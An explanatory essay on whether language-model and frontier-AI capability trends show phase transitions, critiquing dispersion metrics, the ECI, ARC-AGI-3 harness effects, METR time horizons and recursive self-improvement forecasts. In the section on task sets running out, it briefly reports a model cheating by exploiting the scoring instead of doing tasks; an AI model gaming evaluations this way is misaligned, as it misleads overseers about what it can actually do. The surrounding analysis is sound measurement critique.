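Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, claim to have found a transition in a character-level model with 3.6 million parameters. They trained it on Shakespeare using five random seeds. Between epochs 230 and 250, the average length of the correct words it wrote rose steeply from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters. Several other measures changed at around the same time, but the loss curves showed nothing unusual.

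Hong and Hong's main order parameter is the index of dispersion. They split the model's text into windows of 21 words, count the correct words in each window, and divide the variance of these counts by their mean. Independent events that follow a Poisson distribution give a value of 1. Early in training, the index was near 1 for correct words and lower for incorrect words. Later the pattern reversed, which they interpret as a reorganisation of how the model forms words.

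When windows have a fixed number of words and each word is independently correct with probability q, the number of correct words follows a binomial distribution. The baseline should therefore be binomial rather than Poisson, with a dispersion of 1 − q for correct words and q for incorrect ones.

| Share of words that are correct | Dispersion of correct words | Dispersion of incorrect words |
|---|---|---|
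| 5% | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The reversal therefore occurs whenever a model goes from writing mostly wrong words to mostly right ones, even if the change is gradual. Hong and Hong also measured how far the whole distribution of counts departs from a Poisson distribution, but this departure changes with q too, so it isn't independent confirmation. The jump in word length may still reflect a real change in what the model had learned.

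The study falls short of the standard set by the grokking test. It has a control parameter (training time) and several candidate order parameters, but it does not test a series of model sizes, so it cannot show whether the change would become sharper in larger models. Hong and Hong leave finite-size scaling to future work, so "evidence of phase transitions" is too strong a title for what they found.

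In *The Geometry of Thought*, Anderson (2026) makes a similar claim about much larger models, based on more than 25,000 chains of reasoning. In legal reasoning, capturing 95% of the variation in the model's internal states took 501 directions for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 274 for one with 70 billion. In mathematics, it took 501 for both. Anderson calls the change in legal reasoning a phase transition, but two models are too few to show whether a change is abrupt, however many chains of reasoning are recorded from each. The models also come from different releases, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, so size may not be the only cause.

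### Why parameter count is a doubtful size

Anderson's comparison has the same problem as the three-digit addition scores. The number of parameters is the only variable, so there is no separate measure of system size. Even with another control parameter, such as training tokens per parameter, parameter count would be a questionable measure of size. Developers usually change the learning rate and amount of data when they enlarge a network, so two models with equal parameter counts can be quite different systems.

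A test on a family of language models would also differ from Bi and colleagues' experiment because it would enlarge the network while keeping the benchmark the same, whereas increasing p enlarges the task for a fixed network. Larger models may then need less training data per parameter to solve the benchmark, so the curves could shift steadily to one side without crossing at a common point. That would not rule out every kind of phase transition, but it would mean that the chosen variables do not reveal one.

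In a fair test, researchers would fix a rule for how width and depth grow together, vary the data separately at each size, and train many seeds of every combination. They would choose an order parameter in advance, check whether the curves for different sizes cross at a common point, and compare the growth of fluctuations with what several kinds of crossover would produce, including an S-shaped one. They should then predict the curve for a larger model before training it.

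Such a test is feasible for small language models. Suppose the largest model has 1 billion parameters and trains on an average of 20 billion tokens. Training it with 50 seeds at each of 11 amounts of data would take about 6.6 × 10^22 operations, a ninth of the compute used for Chinchilla. Adding five smaller sizes, each half as large as the one above it and with proportionally less data, would raise the total to about 15% of Chinchilla's compute.

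None of the experiments described here applies this full test to a family of language models. Du and colleagues compared language models of only three sizes. Zhao and colleagues used many sizes and seeds, but their small transformers learned only addition, and network size was the control parameter. Repeating their experiment with different amounts of training data at each size would add the missing second variable.

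## Reading trends across frontier models

A researcher can train fifty copies of a small network and choose how much data to use for each. Forecasters of AI progress usually have only a chart of the best models' results by release date. These frontier models come from competing companies that disclose little about how they trained them, and nobody can repeat a period of AI development with less compute to see how the results would change.

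### Why a date is not a control parameter

Successive frontier models differ in many ways, including how much compute they use and how they are trained. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) collects estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Better methods have meanwhile cut the compute needed for a given ability to about a third each year, and some estimates of this improvement are much higher. Because both have improved steadily, a chart of ability against date looks much the same whichever is responsible. Researchers usually credit better methods with whatever gains the growth in compute cannot explain, so they don't measure the two contributions independently.

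Testing conditions also change. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, runs each model with a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and manages its work on a task. METR chooses a suitable scaffold for each model, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* names several in use. Choosing scaffolds this way is a sensible way to find out what each model can do, but a later point on the chart may be higher partly because the scaffold improved.

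A chart of trends across frontier models has no single control parameter and no separate measure of system size, so finite-size scaling does not apply to it. The chart can still support the claim that a line fits past results and the prediction that the line will continue.

### A smooth index and a steep benchmark

Progress in 2026 looked very different on two popular measures. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by Epoch AI, has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules and goals the player must work out without instructions, the best score rose from 0.5% in March to 62.7% in September.

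The two are compatible because of how the index works. Most benchmarks become too easy within one to three years, as Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* notes, so the index stitches 41 of them together. Models that have taken several of the same benchmarks show how the difficulties compare. An S-shaped curve then links the index to the score on each benchmark. In its simplest form, the curve is

score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

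where C is the model's index value, D is the value at which a model scores 50%, and a sets the steepness. At 14 to 15 points a year, six months adds about 7 points. The table shows what that does to two hypothetical benchmarks that both start at 0.5%.

| Index points gained | Score if a = 0.2 | Score if a = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 1.1% | 11% |
| 7 | 2.0% | 58% |
| 10 | 3.6% | 94% |

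Steady progress on the index can therefore produce a rise like the one on ARC-AGI-3. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a benchmark has a steep curve if its questions are about equally hard, because it then responds only to a narrow range of ability. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, gives another reason in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Scores on the benchmark depend on how many actions a player needs compared with people, and the foundation reports a nearly binary pattern in which models that understand a game's mechanics generally play about as efficiently as people do. Each game then behaves much like a thresholded metric.

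ARC Prize calls the September result from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a "step-function change", but the scores in between suggest a steep slope. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%.

Some of the ECI's smoothness comes from how it is constructed. Averaging over many benchmarks dilutes a jump in any one of them, and a record of the best score so far can never fall. Combining several companies' releases also fills gaps that would be visible in one company's series. But the index would still jump if a new model suddenly did much better on most benchmarks, so its steadiness is some evidence that general progress has been gradual. Epoch could test how strong this evidence is by simulating models whose ability jumps, calculating their index values in the usual way, and measuring how much of the jump remains. The result would probably be least reliable where the old benchmarks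 are nearly saturated and scores on the new ones are still near zero, because few models then have informative scores on both.

A deeper problem is that nobody knows whether equal steps on the index are equal steps in ability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has this property, whereas temperature in degrees does. Benchmarks can usually rank models, but a ranking cannot show whether progress is speeding up. Cunningham and colleagues define capability as e^ECI for their calculations. On that scale, a steady gain of 15 index points a year becomes growth by a factor of about 3.3 million a year, although the data and the ranking are the same.

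A single number also hides differences between skills. Most people score nearly perfectly on abstract puzzles and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* uses four scores for this reason. An index like the ECI is a useful summary but a weak candidate for an order parameter.

### One model on two harnesses

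ARC Prize published two results for GPT-6 Astra. They differ only in the harness, the software that connects the model to the games. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so the model can reuse earlier work. The table gives the score at each reasoning setting.

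| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The harness affected scores more than the reasoning setting did. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The best adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. OpenAI had seen a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. It reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that retaining the reasoning and compressing long conversations had tripled the model's scores.

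News coverage widely compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large gain. A chart that switched to the adapter in September would add another 37 points that didn't come from a change in the model. However, the adapter may be the more relevant test of what a customer can do with Astra.

### METR's time horizon

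METR's time horizon expresses ability as the length of a task. Skilled people first attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. It then runs each AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve to its chance of success:

P = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b).

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, b sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works.

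METR first estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, which implies b ≈ 0.8. The formula then gives a 98% chance of success on a one-minute task and 17% on a 16-hour task. These percentages are averages, and results vary among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

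METR's Thomas Kwa and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and found that the horizon had doubled about every 207 days since 2019. They suspected that growth had sped up in 2024. With a larger set of tasks, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time at 89 days for models released since 2024. Forecasts depend heavily on which rate is used. Starting from a horizon of 12 hours, about that of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, a year of growth would lead to about 41 hours (one working week) at the slower rate and 206 hours (about five working weeks) at the faster one.

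The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error the size of the differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Multiplying every horizon by the same number moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope, which could happen if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. ErnestScribbler could not test whether it did.

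The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty for an AI. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes and rose fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour in early 2025, so some of the growth in that period came from the range where difficulty hardly rose.

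### When the task set runs out

METR warns that time-horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with the task set it used through mid-2026. In June 2026, it estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon at 11.3 hours if runs in which the model cheated, for example by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task, counted as failures, and at more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. The two values are about 4.6 doublings apart, which is more than a year of progress even at the 89-day rate. METR did not consider either figure robust.

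In November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that require judgement. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

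The gap between tests and ordinary work may be larger still. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) compares forecasts extrapolated from benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own use of AI. In his comparison, the forecast 80% horizons are 33 times longer than those measured inside OpenAI and 41 times longer than those measured inside Google. Real work relies on context that a test leaves out, and its results are harder to score, so the two horizons may not measure the same thing. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than forecast, which a constant difference between tests and real work would not explain.

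### Testing for a break in the trend

Epoch found that the best score on its index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. A test of such a claim compares a single straight line with two lines joined at a break. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, and choosing the best date for the break can improve the fit further, so the threshold for significance has to be calculated from artificial series with no break, as in Grobys's test for crash patterns.

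Even a significant break may not mark a sudden event. Suppose that progress sped up evenly over three years, from 8 to 16 points a year. Two straight lines with slopes of 10 and 14, joined in the middle, would stay within 0.4 points of that curve. A reader who saw only the fitted lines would conclude that progress had suddenly sped up at the halfway point.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three measures but not on WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine-learning problems. WeirdML V2 had only about a year of data from before the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so the analysis could easily have missed an acceleration there. The other three measures are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. This makes those fields natural targets for reinforcement learning,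 which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.

A new training method could plausibly steepen a trend line without a critical point. *METR time horizons now 10x year* explains the faster growth in time horizons this way and predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of training compute and can no longer expand as quickly. The growth rate of Epoch's index has changed little so far, from about 15 points a year in data to December 2025 to 14 in data to September 2026.

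METR found a newer break at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, after examining the company's internal data for 11 weeks for a report published on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single step up at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change in pace. The unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend.

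Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises further reasons for caution from METR. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make a break measured against that period look larger than one measured against a longer history.

### Forecasts that reach infinity

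Some forecasts assume that each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes 120 days and each later one takes 90% as long as the last. Infinitely many doublings then fit into 120/(1 − 0.9) = 1,200 days, so the horizon becomes infinite on a fixed date, which never happens with exponential growth. As that date approaches, the horizon grows as a negative power of the time remaining, as the crash risk does in the Johansen-Ledoit-Sornette model.

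An AI would have an infinite horizon if it succeeded at no less than half of the tasks of any length, which would not require infinite intelligence. A system as capable as a skilled person might meet this standard, so the forecast has some logic. But this does not establish when such a system will arrive, and the date is very hard to determine from early data.

| Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for the first three doublings | Date of infinity |
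|---|---|---|
| 90% as long | 325 days | day 1,200 |
| 95% as long | 342 days | day 2,400 |
| Equally long | 360 days | never |

On day 342, the horizons on the first two curves differ by only 14%, while a systematic error could shift them by a factor of 2.3. But one curve reaches infinity more than three years before the other.

METR fitted an exponential curve and a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a finite date, to data on models from 2019 to March 2025. The exponential fit much better. That counts against a strong upward bend in those years, but not against a slight one or one that began later.

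AI 2027, an influential scenario published in 2025, included a superexponential curve of this kind. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (2025) noted that the curve predicted an 80% horizon of 4 hours by the end of that year, while GPT-5 had just scored 25 minutes. Reaching 4 hours by then would have required a doubling about every 45 days. One missed forecast does not rule out all superexponential curves, since a supporter can always choose a later date.

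### Whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration

The usual argument for a superexponential curve is that AI helps to build better AI. Cunningham and colleagues turn this feedback loop into a measurable condition. They define algorithmic efficiency, A, as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given ability. E is the percentage by which the rate of improvement, dA/dt, rises when A rises by 1%, with compute and the number of researchers held fixed. Growth slows down if E is below 1, is exponential if E equals 1, and keeps speeding up without any increase in outside inputs if E is above 1. They call this last case self-sustaining acceleration.

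If E stayed constant above 1, A would become infinite at a finite date. If efficiency initially grew at a rate that would triple it in a year, this would take about 4.6 years for E = 1.2 and 9.1 years for E = 1.1. Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" only for this outcome. They do not assume that self-sustaining acceleration will lead to it, because E can fall. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. AI might also speed up only some parts of research, and the other parts would then hold up progress.

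To estimate whether the condition holds, they multiply three numbers:

1. The return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, which gives 1.
2. The proportional rise in research effort from one more ECI point.
3. The ECI points gained when efficiency grows by a factor of e, or 2.72. Epoch's data give about 6.5.

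The product exceeds 1 if an extra index point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in early 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was not yet self-sustaining in September 2026. They also think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, and that the gain per point is rising.

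The conclusion is sensitive to how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. One cited estimate is tenfold a year instead of threefold. At that rate, if research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the 9% figure would exceed it. If productivity doubles, which is the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, the 9% figure drops to 4% per point, below both thresholds.

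METR's November report attributes about 80% of Anthropic's faster progress to the use of AI, but this does not settle the matter. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that Anthropic removed most of the supporting reasoning from the public version. AI can also raise the pace of research to a new level without making it keep rising once compute and staff stop growing. In informal polls, employees estimated that the best internal model made them about twelve times as productive, which METR considers very weak evidence. Even a twelvefold gain would reach 15% per point only if that model were no more than 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Opus 4.8 was already that far ahead.

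Cunningham and colleagues would like companies to measure the second number in a randomised trial. One group of researchers could work with a newer model and another with an older one. If the two models were four index points apart, the group with the newer model would have to do about 85% more research to reach the 15% threshold.
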